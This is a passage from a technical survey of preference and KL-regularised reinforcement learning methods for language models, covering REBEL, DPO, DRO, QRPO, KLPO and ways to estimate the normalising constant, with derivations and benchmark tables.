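*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) takes two outputs for the same prompt and penalises the squared gap between their difference in reward and their difference in β times the log-ratio. One output comes from the current model, and the other comes from the current model or a fixed dataset. If the fit is exact on all pairs, β times the log-ratio equals the reward plus a constant for each prompt. That constant must be −β log Z because probabilities sum to one.

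REBEL measures the log-ratio relative to the model at the start of each round, so a round is a mirror descent step if its regression is solved exactly. With a fixed reference, the first round is already a regression towards π*. REBEL needs no clipping or value network, whereas PPO usually keeps four large networks in memory: the model, the reference, the reward model and the value network. Gao and colleagues report that, with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL produced better summaries than PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

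DPO makes the same subtraction but needs only a record of which output people preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Replacing the reward difference by the difference in log-ratios, and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences, gives the loss

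−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

where y_w is the preferred output and y_l the rejected one. The language model thereby takes over the job of the reward model, and β times its log-ratio is its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this costs no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and have the same target, and every such group of reward functions includes one that a log-ratio can express.

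If C and A have rewards of 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer C 73% of the time. Given many comparisons in that proportion, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 4, which is the correct value. But if there is only one comparison and C won it, the loss keeps falling however large the difference becomes. DPO therefore relies on disagreement among the labels, or on what the network learns from similar pairs, to settle on the correct difference.

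The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight

β σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w)

The weight is largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

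A preference label also discards the size of a reward difference, which REBEL keeps. If a reward model labels the pairs by choosing the higher score, "B beats A" and "C beats A" are the same kind of label, although the reward differences are 0.5 and 1.

### When both probabilities fall

A pair fixes only the odds between its two outputs. Suppose that the training data contain one pair, C and A:

| Distribution | A | C | B and D together | Odds of C to A |
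|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 4% | 26% | 0.057 |
| Target | 13.3% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 3.12 |
| Another exact fit | 1% | 3.1% | 95.9% | 3.12 |

The last two rows fit the pair equally well. In the last row, C is less likely than it was before training, and the two answers that are not in the data have nearly all the probability. Pairs that linked all four answers, such as A with B, B with C and C with D, would fix every ratio, so only the target would fit. For real text, no dataset can link more than a tiny fraction of the possible outputs.

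Whether training reaches such a solution depends on how the network generalises. In a model with a separate score for each answer, the gradient raises C's score and lowers A's by the same amount. Training stops with C at 45%, A at 15%, B at 38% and D at 1.5%, so C gains probability. Suppose instead that the network has a single adjustable weight, and raising it by 1 adds 1 to C's score and 3 to D's. Fitting the pair requires a weight of 4, which adds 12 to D's score. D then has 99.8% of the probability and C has 0.13%. This does no harm if D is a good answer, but the training data contain no information about D.

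Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier reports of both effects in DPO-like training. Pal and colleagues (2024) observed that the probabilities of preferred and rejected outputs often fall together, and Razin and colleagues (2025) linked this to probability drifting towards outputs unlike those in the data. Matrenok and colleagues argue that a known Z prevents the drift because each output then has its own fixed target. This works well in the example, where the equations for A and C alone would leave exactly 45.3% for B and D. The argument is weaker for long texts, because any particular 1,000-token output has a negligible probability under both the reference model and the target. Fixing the probabilities of every output in a dataset therefore still leaves almost all the probability unconstrained.

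It is also sometimes correct for both probabilities to fall. The target lowers the probability of every output whose reward is below β log Z. In the example, it lowers the probabilities of both outputs in a pair with rewards of 0 and 0.3, and raises those of both B and C. A loss that uses only differences between the two outputs in a pair cannot distinguish these cases.

### Good answers that never appear in a pair

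DPO can collect new pairs from the current model during training, but this does not guarantee that it finds rare answers. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two possible answers, the better of which the reference model rarely gives. With constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the penalised objective for the first

½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds, each with one new pair. That is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but 134,000 at β = 0.01.

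XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the log-probability of outputs drawn from the reference model. This encourages exploration because, in the exact equation, a lower log-ratio for an output with a given reward implies a larger β log Z, which is the highest value the penalised objective can reach. The extra term therefore favours models that correspond to an optimistic estimate, in which better outputs exist elsewhere. Further sampling either finds those outputs or yields new comparisons that correct the estimate.

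The number of rounds XPO needs does not grow exponentially in 1/β, because it depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution, rather than the reference model, covers the outputs of all the models under consideration. The difficulty is computing the updates, since the new loss is not convex and probably gets harder to minimise as β shrinks. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

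### Learning the constant

The constant can also be an output of a second network. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) introduces DRO, which trains the language model and a value function V(x) together on the loss

E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²]

With full coverage and sufficiently flexible networks, there is a unique minimum, at which the model equals π* and V(x) equals β log Z(x). If V(x) were too high, all the log-ratios would have to be too low, and the probabilities would not sum to one.

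DRO needs only one scored output per prompt, such as an answer that a user rated, instead of a pair. But if each prompt appears with only one output, a value function V that memorised every reward would bring the loss to zero without changing the language model. Training works only because V has to generalise across prompts, so that an unusually good output scores above V's prediction and an unusually bad one scores below it.

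A simpler variant of DRO trains only the language model and replaces the value function with a variance computed over the batch. It beat the model it started from in side-by-side comparisons on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat prompts with scored answers, but was less competitive than the version with a value function. The paper concludes that good results require learning a value function alongside the language model. However, the simpler variant was probably handicapped by having a single output per prompt, because a batch then gives only an average over different prompts.

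Research on generative flow networks arrived at the same loss from another direction. These models build an object step by step and learn to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given positive weight. One can picture a flow of size Z(x) that enters at the empty text and divides at each token in the proportions of the model's probabilities. The flow that reaches a finished output is Z(x)π(y|x), and it should equal the output's weight, π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β). The trajectory balance loss penalises the squared logarithm of their ratio:

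[log(Z(x) π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))]²

Multiplying this by β² gives the DRO loss, with V(x) written as β log Z(x).

Hu and colleagues (2023) applied flow networks to language models in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They fine-tuned models to sample from distributions that left-to-right generation cannot sample directly, such as the distribution over texts that could fill a gap in a passage. They also treated a chain of reasoning as a hidden variable between a question and its answer, and trained the model to sample these chains. They report that this method adapted models to multi-step reasoning and tool use with little data.

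FlowRL (2025) applied the trajectory balance loss to reasoning problems with checkable answers, aiming to keep solutions more varied than reward maximisation does. It estimates the constant with a small three-layer network whose input is a frozen numerical summary of the prompt. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses the fact that the loss tolerates old data to have some machines generate outputs while others train. Neither group waits for the other, which raises throughput. It estimates the constant from each batch instead of training a network for it.

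*Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reran FlowRL alongside GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. FlowRL's average first-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's, at 27.1% against 29.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 36.5% against 37.2% with 7 billion parameters. FlowRL learned faster and scored higher when a batch estimate replaced its learned constant. This looks like the opposite of the DRO result, but here each prompt had eight rollouts, so the batch contained direct information about that prompt's constant.

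### The learned constant as a measure of difficulty

Kim and colleagues found a further use for the learned constant. They replace π_ref in the trajectory balance loss with π_old, the model that generated the current batch. For outputs from π_old, the constant that minimises the loss is the average of everything else in the bracket, which gives

β log Z = p + β KL(π_old‖π)

where p is the success rate of π_old on the prompt. In their training runs, the average of the KL term stayed below 0.004 because each update moved the model very little. They drop it and read β log Z directly as the model's current accuracy.

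This works because the model stays far from its target. At their setting of β = 0.05, the exact constant for a pass-or-fail reward is quite different from the success rate:

| Success rate of π_old | Exact β log Z | Best-fitting constant if the model has barely moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If training reached the target in each round, the constant would rise towards the values in the middle column, which barely differ between moderately hard and easy prompts. In practice, the small network learns a value close to the average reward, so it measures difficulty well but is a poor estimate of the target's normalising constant.

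Kim and colleagues use the estimates to pick, at each step, the prompts with a predicted accuracy closest to 50%. Computing the constant for all of the roughly 40,000 prompts takes a fraction of a second, while a training step takes about five minutes. Their method, PACED-RL, also replays earlier correct outputs, giving priority to prompts where the predicted accuracy had the largest error. The next table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks. MoPPS predicts difficulty from each prompt's past results, and LILO generates rollouts for extra prompts and discards the least useful.

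| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model | Rollouts relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.1% | 37.2% | 1 |
| FlowRL | 27.1% | 36.5% | 1 |
| MoPPS | 30.4% | 38.6% | 1 |
| LILO | 31.2% | 40.1% | 4 |
| PACED-RL | 32.1% | 40.1% | 1 |

PACED-RL matched or beat LILO with a quarter of the rollouts, but without replay its average for the smaller model was 30.2%, about the same as MoPPS's. The learned constant seems to indicate difficulty as well as a record of past results does, and replay provided the rest of the gain. For every method, Kim and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which probably raises all the scores somewhat.

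PACED-RL increased the share of AIME competition problems that a model solved at least once in up to 256 attempts, by up to 14.2% relative to GRPO and up to 9.1% relative to FlowRL. This comparison combines the effects of the loss, the choice of prompts and the replay, so it does not show that matching a distribution was what preserved variety.

### Replacing the reward by its rank

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) is the method, mentioned earlier, in which Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward by its rank. An output's rank is the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, ranks under the reference model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The normalising constant is then the same for every prompt:

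Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, Z is 2,203. The target multiplies the probability of an output of rank 1 by e^10/2,203, or 10, and that of the median output by e^5/2,203, or 0.067. An output gains probability only if its rank exceeds β log Z, which is 0.77, so only the top 23% of outputs do. At β = 0.01, only the top 5% gain probability.

The training data can consist of single outputs, and the loss is the squared loss from the start of this section with the rank in place of r. Before training, the developer generates a few outputs from the reference model for each prompt and scores them. During training, the estimated rank of an output is the fraction of these scores that its own score equals or exceeds.

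Changing the reward also changes the target, which now resembles best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, or 11 at β = 0.1. The resemblance is closest for the highest-ranked outputs. Best-of-11 multiplies the probability of the best outputs by 11 and that of the median output by 0.011. A developer who wants a different shape can also apply an increasing function f to the rank, and Z is still easy to compute as the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. The logarithm gives best-of-N exactly, though it performed slightly worse in preliminary experiments. The choice of f makes little difference when β is small. Matrenok and colleagues show that all smooth increasing functions with a finite value and a positive slope at rank 1 lead to nearly the same target, once β is rescaled to match the slope.

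Ranks work badly when many outputs tie. In the four-answer example, A has rank 0.70 because 70% of the reference model's outputs score no higher than A, and all of those outputs are A itself. B has rank 0.95, and C and D have rank 1. At β = 0.25 the target becomes A 45%, B 44%, C 9% and D 2%, which is far worse than the original target. With a pass-or-fail reward and success rate P, every failure has rank 1 − P and every success has rank 1, so the two differ by only P. If P = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of success by 1.1, whereas the original reward would multiply them by 22,000. Matrenok and colleagues derive the correct Z for rewards with few values but leave testing it to future work.

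### Where the noise goes

Fixing Z moves the estimation problem into the rank. With n reference outputs, the standard deviation of the estimated rank is

√(q(1 − q)/n)

where q is the true rank. For a median output this is 0.5 with one reference output and 0.11 with twenty. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, a direct estimate of β log Z would need an infeasible number of samples to be this precise.

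The remaining noise also does less harm, because the estimated rank is correct on average. Regression fits averages, so errors on different prompts tend to cancel if the network generalises across them. By contrast, the logarithm of an estimated Z is too low on average, and more prompts would not correct that.

The formula also predicts when extra reference outputs help. When the training outputs came from the reference model, QRPO's results improved steadily as Matrenok and colleagues generated more reference outputs. Most training outputs from a stronger model ranked near the top, where q(1 − q) is small, and one to three reference outputs were enough.

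### How well QRPO works

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses average log-probability per token and no reference model. They trained 225 models with each algorithm, varying the starting model, the dataset, the learning rate, β and the source of the training outputs. They chose the best settings on separate validation data and repeated the final runs with three random seeds. The first column below gives the average share of tests that the models' programs passed on LeetCode problems. The other columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers. The starting models are Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and the training datasets are Magpie and UltraFeedback.

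| Method | LeetCode | Llama, Magpie | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.2% | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 26.1% | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 32.7% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO has the best or equal-best score in every column. The model scored 20.9% on LeetCode before training, so both DPO and QRPO improved it much. Their scores differ by 2.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.0 across seeds, on about 114 test problems. Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's advantage to its use of individual scores, which preference labels discard. REBEL's result fits this explanation poorly, because REBEL uses the size of reward differences and still scored below DPO. Its low score may be due to a coarse search over β, since the three values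 tried for LeetCode were a factor of 100 apart.

The scores do seem to help with a known fault of preference training, where models learn to write longer answers whether or not length improves them. The reward model in the chat experiments was built to resist this bias. In the Llama models trained on Magpie, the implicit rewards of DPO and SimPO still rose with length, while those of QRPO and REBEL showed little such trend.

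It is less clear how closely the trained models approached the QRPO target. The probabilities moved in the predicted directions. In one dataset, the preferred outputs had an average rank of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.77, the preferred outputs became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely. But the best chat results came from β = 0.0003, where the regression targets are extreme. With one reference output, the estimated rank is either 0 or 1, and the loss is then smallest at a log-ratio of about −3,325 or +8, respectively. A single pass through a dataset could not bring a model near −3,325.

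At such a small β, nearly all the training makes outputs less likely, and the network's generalisation determines which outputs gain probability. Matrenok and colleagues saw these runs improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply. They consider the setting unsuitable for models that must keep many different skills, and recommend several rounds of training with a larger β and an updated reference model. New rounds also solve a problem specific to ranks. Once nearly all of a model's outputs beat those of the original reference model, their ranks are all close to 1, and the differences in reward become too small to separate better outputs from worse ones.

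## Estimating the normalising constant during repeated updates

With a fixed reference model, a developer can estimate each prompt's normalising constant once, before training. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) draws N outputs per prompt, averages exp(r/β) over them, and uses β times the logarithm of that average for the whole run. A single estimate doesn't work with mirror descent steps, because each step reweights the model that generated the latest rollouts, which changes the constant. The developer has to estimate each new constant from the current batch, which often contains 16 or fewer rollouts per prompt.

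Call the model that generated a batch the sampler, and write μ for it. Each step fits the log-ratio equation from the previous section, with μ in place of π_ref, by least squares:

β log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) = r(x,y) − c(x)

The correct intercept c(x) is β log Z(x), where Z(x) is now the average of exp(r/β) over the sampler's outputs. Developers replace this intercept with a quantity that is easier to compute, which can change both the target distribution and the stability of training.

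### Rollouts from an older model

Generating text takes most of the time in this kind of training. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) reports one setup in which generation took 90% of the time when the model produced a small new batch for every update. Developers therefore generate large batches and make many updates from each, or let some machines generate while others train. Either way, most of the text used for training comes from a version of the model that is several updates old.

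The fast software used to generate text and the software used for training can compute different probabilities for the same text, even with identical parameters, because their numerical routines differ. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which sudden increases in this difference contributed to the collapse of GRPO runs.

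The usual correction multiplies the contribution of each token or output by an importance ratio, π/μ. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.5% higher than the sampler did, the ratio for the whole output is about 150, and a few such outputs can dominate a batch. Clipping the ratios, as PPO and GRPO do, limits this effect but biases the update, and it cannot prevent the first update after sampling from being too large.

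In the regression, the same output has a log-ratio of 5, which at β = 0.02 changes the residual by only 0.1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the gradient of the penalised objective, computed from the sampler's outputs, is the regression's gradient with each output's contribution multiplied by π/μ. The regression omits this factor, which does not change the optimum if the network can represent the target. Otherwise the two methods can converge to different models, because the regression minimises the average squared log of π/π* over the sampler's outputs instead of the reverse KL.

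Stale rollouts are also why the intercept matters. An error in the intercept biases training once the model differs from the sampler; until then, the intercept is only a baseline.

Using rollouts from several old versions of the sampler causes a further problem, because each version has its own target. In the four-answer example, the target is 13% for A when the original model is the sampler and 0.4% when the sampler has taken one exact step. No model can fit both, so even with a network of unlimited capacity, the result depends on how many rollouts each version contributed. Ritter and colleagues avoid this by discarding all stored rollouts whenever they update the sampler. Zhang keeps them and compares each one only with the version that generated it.

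### Three intercepts

The direct approach is to estimate β log Z from the batch:

ĉ = β log[(1/n) Σ exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β)]

In the four-answer example the correct value is 0.416. The batch A, A, A, B gives 0.24, and replacing B with C gives 0.67.

According to Xu and colleagues, Moonshot AI used the average reward itself as the estimate when training Kimi K1.5 and K2. In the example, the average reward is 0.175. This estimate is close to the correct value when β is large but too low when β is small, as it was for guided generation.

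Zhang's method, KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), treats c as a free number and chooses the value that minimises the squared error for the current model. The best constant in a least-squares fit is the average of what it has to match, so

c = E_μ[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))] = E_μ[r(x,y)] + β KL(μ‖π)

Statisticians call this profiling. When a step begins, π equals μ, the KL term is zero, and the profiled intercept is the mean reward. As π moves away from μ, the intercept rises, and at the target it equals β log Z. In the example, the KL from the original model to the target is 0.963 nats, so the intercept at the target is 0.175 + 0.25 × 0.963 = 0.416. The mean-reward rule is therefore equivalent to fixing the profiled intercept at its starting value.

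Some preference methods do the same thing. SPPO (2024) uses an output's win rate against the sampler as the reward and sets the intercept to 1/2, which is the sampler's average win rate against itself. GPO (2025) uses preference scores that average zero and sets the intercept to zero. Zhang notes that both choices leave out the KL term.

For whole outputs, the developer estimates the profiled intercept by averaging r − β log(π/μ) over the rollouts for one prompt, and recomputes it at every update. The resulting loss equals the sum of REBEL's squared differences over all pairs in the batch. It has the same weakness, because it determines only the odds between outputs in the batch.

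A single rollout per prompt gives no signal. With only one rollout, the profiled intercept cancels the residual completely, and the batch estimate ĉ equals the rollout's own reward, so the residual is zero at the start of the step. Averaging over different prompts does not help, because each prompt has its own normalising constant.

### What the mean-reward rule optimises

Setting c to the mean reward gives target probabilities that no model can match. In the four-answer example, the target log-ratios are −0.7 for A, 1.3 for B and 3.3 for C and D, so the corresponding probabilities add up to 2.62 instead of 1. The best valid model can only approximate these targets, and Xu and colleagues derive exactly how it differs from them.

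Let z be the ratio π/μ for an output and r̄ the sampler's mean reward. Minimising the squared error subject to the probabilities summing to one requires a Lagrange multiplier λ, and the solution satisfies

β log z + (λ/β) z = r − r̄

Without the term in z, this would be the ordinary mirror descent target. With it, the equation has the same form as the one for the chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues designed against reward errors. The mean-reward rule is therefore the exact solution of a different problem, which is to maximise

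E_π[r] − β KL(π‖μ) − (λ/(2β)) χ²(π‖μ)

where χ²(π‖μ) is the sampler's average of (z − 1)². Nobody sets the weight on this extra penalty, because λ follows from the rewards and from β.

In the example, λ/β is 0.092, and the rule gives these probabilities:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 13.3% | 35.0% | 41.4% | 10.3% | 0.692 |
| Mean-reward rule | 29.8% | 46.5% | 19.0% | 4.8% | 0.470 |

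C and D keep their 4-to-1 odds, since outputs with equal rewards have equal ratios. The step is simply more cautious.

For pass-or-fail rewards with success rate p, λ/β approaches p(1 − p) as β shrinks, so the chi-squared penalty still applies even when the stated KL penalty is close to zero. For a wrong output, the term in z becomes negligible and the equation reduces to β log z = −p, so the rule multiplies the probability of each wrong output by about exp(−p/β). The exact step multiplies it by about exp(−1/β)/p. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the rule's factor is e^−5, or about 0.007, and the exact step's factor is 10e^−50, or about 2 × 10^−21.

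The next table gives the success rate after one step, with unlimited rollouts and a perfect fit:

| Success rate before | Mean-reward rule, β = 0.1 | Exact step, β = 0.1 | Mean-reward rule, β = 0.02 | Exact step, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 99.6% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 75% | over 99.9% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rule restricts updates most on hard prompts, even though the weight p(1 − p) is small there. Moving all the probability to correct outputs gives a chi-squared divergence of (1 − p)/p, so the total penalty is about (1 − p)²/2. This is 0.41 at a success rate of 10% and 0.005 at 90%. With β = 0.02, the KL penalty for the same move would be only 0.046 at a 10% success rate.

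Such caution is a drawback if the rewards are accurate and rollouts are plentiful, because training then needs more steps. But at β = 0.02, even the mean-reward rule's ideal solution would raise a 10% success rate to 99% in one step. No real update changes the success rate that much, so the ideal solutions explain only part of how the rules behave in practice.

### Why the exact step needs more rollouts

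The batch estimate can be badly wrong when a batch contains no successes, as in the earlier example with sixteen rollouts. Xu and colleagues find that the typical error in the target log-ratio can be as large as 1/β with fewer than about 1/p rollouts, and falls roughly as √((1 − p)/(pn)) with more. In a batch with no successes, the batch estimate and the mean reward are both 0. If p = 0.01 and β = 0.02, the batch estimate is then 0.91 below its correct value, while the mean reward is only 0.01 below its own.

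A batch without successes does no direct harm, since every output then has a target log-ratio of zero under either rule. The trouble comes from what other batches ask for. Suppose that p = 0.1, β = 0.02 and n = 16. A third of batches contain exactly one success, and 19% contain none. In their analysis and their experiments, Xu and colleagues leave an output's own reward out of its intercept, while Ritter and colleagues include it. The target log-ratios are:

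| Intercept | Correct output, one success in the batch | Wrong output, one success | Correct output, two successes | Wrong output, two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact β log Z | 2.3 | −47.7 | 2.3 | −47.7 |
| Batch estimate, own reward left out | 50 | −47.3 | 2.7 | −48.0 |
| Batch estimate, own reward included | 2.8 | −47.2 | 2.1 | −47.9 |
| Mean reward, own reward left out | 50 | −3.3 | 46.7 | −6.7 |

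With a batch estimate, the target for a wrong output is about −47 if any other rollout succeeded and zero if none did. With the mean reward, the target changes gradually, from 0 to −3.3 to −6.7. The mean-reward rule's targets for correct outputs are far too high, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and only the requirement that probabilities sum to one would counteract this.

A few gradient steps don't reach any of these targets, so the size of the first push may matter more. At the start of a step, each output's push is its reward minus the intercept. With the exact intercept of 0.954, the push is 0.05 for a correct output and −0.95 for a wrong one. With the mean reward as the intercept, it is 0.9 for a correct output and −0.1 for a wrong one. The average gradient is the same, but the average squared push is 0.82 with the exact intercept and 0.09 with the mean reward, so the exact intercept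 makes the gradient much noisier if the outputs' individual gradients are of similar size. The exact intercept also makes training consist almost entirely of lowering the probabilities of wrong outputs, which Du and colleagues warned can make training unstable.

The comparison reverses on easier prompts. At a 50% success rate, the typical sampling error in the target log-ratio is about 0.25 for the batch estimate and 6 for the mean reward. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting β to each prompt's success rate, but leave this for future work. The batch estimate also becomes easier during training, because 1/p falls as the model improves, but it remains difficult on prompts that the model still rarely solves.

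### Results on competition mathematics

Xu and colleagues trained two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 512 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt in each batch. They made 16 updates per batch, so the last update used rollouts from a model 15 updates old. The on-policy run instead generated new rollouts for every update. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts per problem. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes one importance ratio for the whole output, averaged over its tokens.

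| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| On-policy gradient | 18.5% | not reported |
| Mean-reward rule, best β | 19.6% | 44.0% |
| Mean-reward rule, worst β tried | 17.6% | 42.6% |

The mean-reward rule clearly beat GRPO at every reported β. On the smaller model, most of GRPO's deficit seems to come from stale rollouts, since the on-policy run had none. The mean-reward rule matched that run's accuracy in less than a quarter of the time per token. This time saving comes from the larger batches, so any method that tolerates stale rollouts would get it too.

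The advantage over GSPO disappeared on the larger model. GSPO was 2.5 points better on the 2024 problems and 2.6 points worse on the 2025 ones.

The batch estimate did much worse. Its training curves were highly unstable, and a run could collapse even with a much larger β than the mean-reward rule used. Xu and colleagues also found that the largest falls in log-probability during training were bigger under the batch estimate, as their theory predicts. This supports the explanation based on wrong outputs but doesn't show that those falls caused the collapse.

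The evidence covers only mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards. The two competitions have 60 problems in total, so one problem changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The headline results use the best β for each model. On the smaller model, accuracy went from 19.6% to 17.6% and back to 19.6% as β rose from 0.005 to 0.01 to 0.02. This variation looks more like noise than an effect of β, and it is larger than the rule's lead over on-policy training.

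The experiments also differ from the theory in two ways. They used rewards of −1 and 1, which doubles the range, so their β of 0.02 corresponds to 0.01 in the formulas above. They divided each output's loss by its length. Repeating the derivation with this weighting multiplies the term in z by the length, so the implied chi-squared penalty would be heavier for long outputs.

### A batch estimate that trained stably

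Ritter and colleagues report the opposite experience with the batch estimate. Their method, OAPL, fits the log-ratio equation using the estimate ĉ and the probabilities that the text-generating software recorded. It updates the sampler only occasionally. In their coding experiments, training worked without importance ratios or clipping even when the sampler was up to about 400 updates old.

On three sets of mathematics competition problems from 2025, OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance ratios. This comparison uses each run's highest accuracy, averaged over three runs, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, OAPL matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, while generating about a third as many outputs in training. It also raised the share of problems solved within k attempts for every k from 1 to 256,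 so it did not gain first-attempt accuracy by making outputs less varied.

It is unclear why the batch estimate was stable in one set of experiments and not in the other. One difference is that Ritter and colleagues include an output's own reward in the estimate. The sum inside ĉ is then at least exp(r/β) for that output, so its target log-ratio cannot exceed log n, or 2.8 for 16 rollouts. Without that reward, the target can be as high as the reward range divided by β. The two groups also trained different models on different schedules. The size of β matters too, since all the intercepts are nearly equal when it is large compared with the range of rewards.

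OAPL has no penalty towards the original model. With accurate steps, its distribution would therefore keep sharpening, as if β were shrinking.

### KLPO one token at a time

Requiring several rollouts per prompt wastes time when a model works as an agent and calls tools for minutes before it finishes, because fast rollouts have to wait for slow ones to the same prompt. The main version of KLPO avoids this by applying the profiled regression to each token.

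Let s be the text so far. The reward for choosing token a is its advantage under the sampler, meaning the average final reward if the sampler continues from sa, minus the average if it continues from s. Advantages average zero over the sampler's choices, so the profiled intercept is just

β KL(μ(·|s)‖π(·|s))

The two networks' next-token probabilities are enough to compute this, without any other rollout.

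The advantage itself is unknown, and estimating it would normally take a second network. Zhang proves that the final reward R can replace it. For each token of a rollout, the update follows

(R − β log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s))) × (∇log π(a|s) − E_μ[∇log π(·|s)])

The second bracket is the token's gradient minus the sampler's average gradient at the same position. Its average over the sampler's choices is zero, so any part of the reward that does not depend on the choice of token contributes nothing on average. Random variation from the later tokens also averages out, which leaves the gradient of the regression on the true advantages.

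Crediting each token with the final reward of a single rollout adds noise. In the version of the four-answer example where A and C begin with token *a*, the average reward after *a* is 0.054. A single rollout gives *a* a credit of 0 or 1, so it takes many rollouts for the credits to average out to 0.054. In a long output, the same final reward multiplies the gradient of every token, including tokens that didn't affect the result.

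Computing the sampler's average gradient exactly requires its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Zhang proves that a developer can instead draw one or more extra tokens from the sampler at each position and average the gradient over those. The draws must be independent of the rollout, because using the rollout's own token would make the bracketed term zero.

Storing only the most probable tokens, or only the sampled token, and treating the rest of the vocabulary as one item takes less space, but it underestimates the KL by exactly the divergence within the merged group. The update is then no longer exact, and adding a constant to every reward can change it.

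All these results are mathematical. They show that the average gradient is correct and that the token-level target is the only minimum if the network can represent it. They assume complete rollouts, correct records of the sampler's probabilities, and no filtering by outcome. Dividing each rollout's loss by its length, as Xu and colleagues did, breaks the exact equivalence. Zhang reports no experiments and leaves large-scale tests and convergence analysis to future work. It is therefore unknown whether training from one rollout per prompt is stable, or whether the noise cancels the savings from generating fewer rollouts.

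### Token-level and whole-output targets

Even with unlimited data, token-level KLPO aims at a different distribution from the whole-output regression. Its target for each token uses the average reward of the continuations, which, as guided generation showed, undervalues a token that occasionally leads to a very good answer. One exact step in the two-token example gives:

| Target | A | B | C | D | Penalised objective |
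|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-output | 13.3% | 35.0% | 41.4% | 10.3% | 0.416 |
| Token-level | 7.5% | 53.5% | 23.2% | 15.8% | 0.387 |

C and D have equal rewards, but the odds of C against D fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1 under the token-level target. The whole-output target divides every output's weight by the same Z. The token-level target has a separate normalising constant at each position and divides an output's weight by the product of these constants. The constant is 3.14 after the first token of C and 1.15 after the first token of D, so C's weight falls more. Zhang shows that the two targets agree only if this product is the same for every output to a prompt. Replacing the advantages with differences in soft value would restore the whole-output target, but the developer would need the soft value of every partial text.

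The token-level target has an advantage when part of the text comes from outside the model. Zhang gives the example of a model with only one possible action, after which the environment returns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every model earns 0.5 on average. But at β = 0.25, the whole-output formula gives a target that succeeds 98% of the time and a maximum objective value of 0.83, because it reweights the environment's random outcome as if the model controlled it. The token-level target changes only the model's own choices, so it correctly leaves the success rate at 50%.

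## What free energy and energy-based models explain

The intercept β log Z that these training methods estimate is the negative of what physicists call a free energy. A physical system at temperature T occupies each state with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the state's energy (in units that make Boltzmann's constant 1). The sum of these factors over all states is the partition function, and the free energy is −T times its logarithm. Energy-based models use the same form for any kind of data. A function assigns each output an energy, and outputs with lower energy are more probable.

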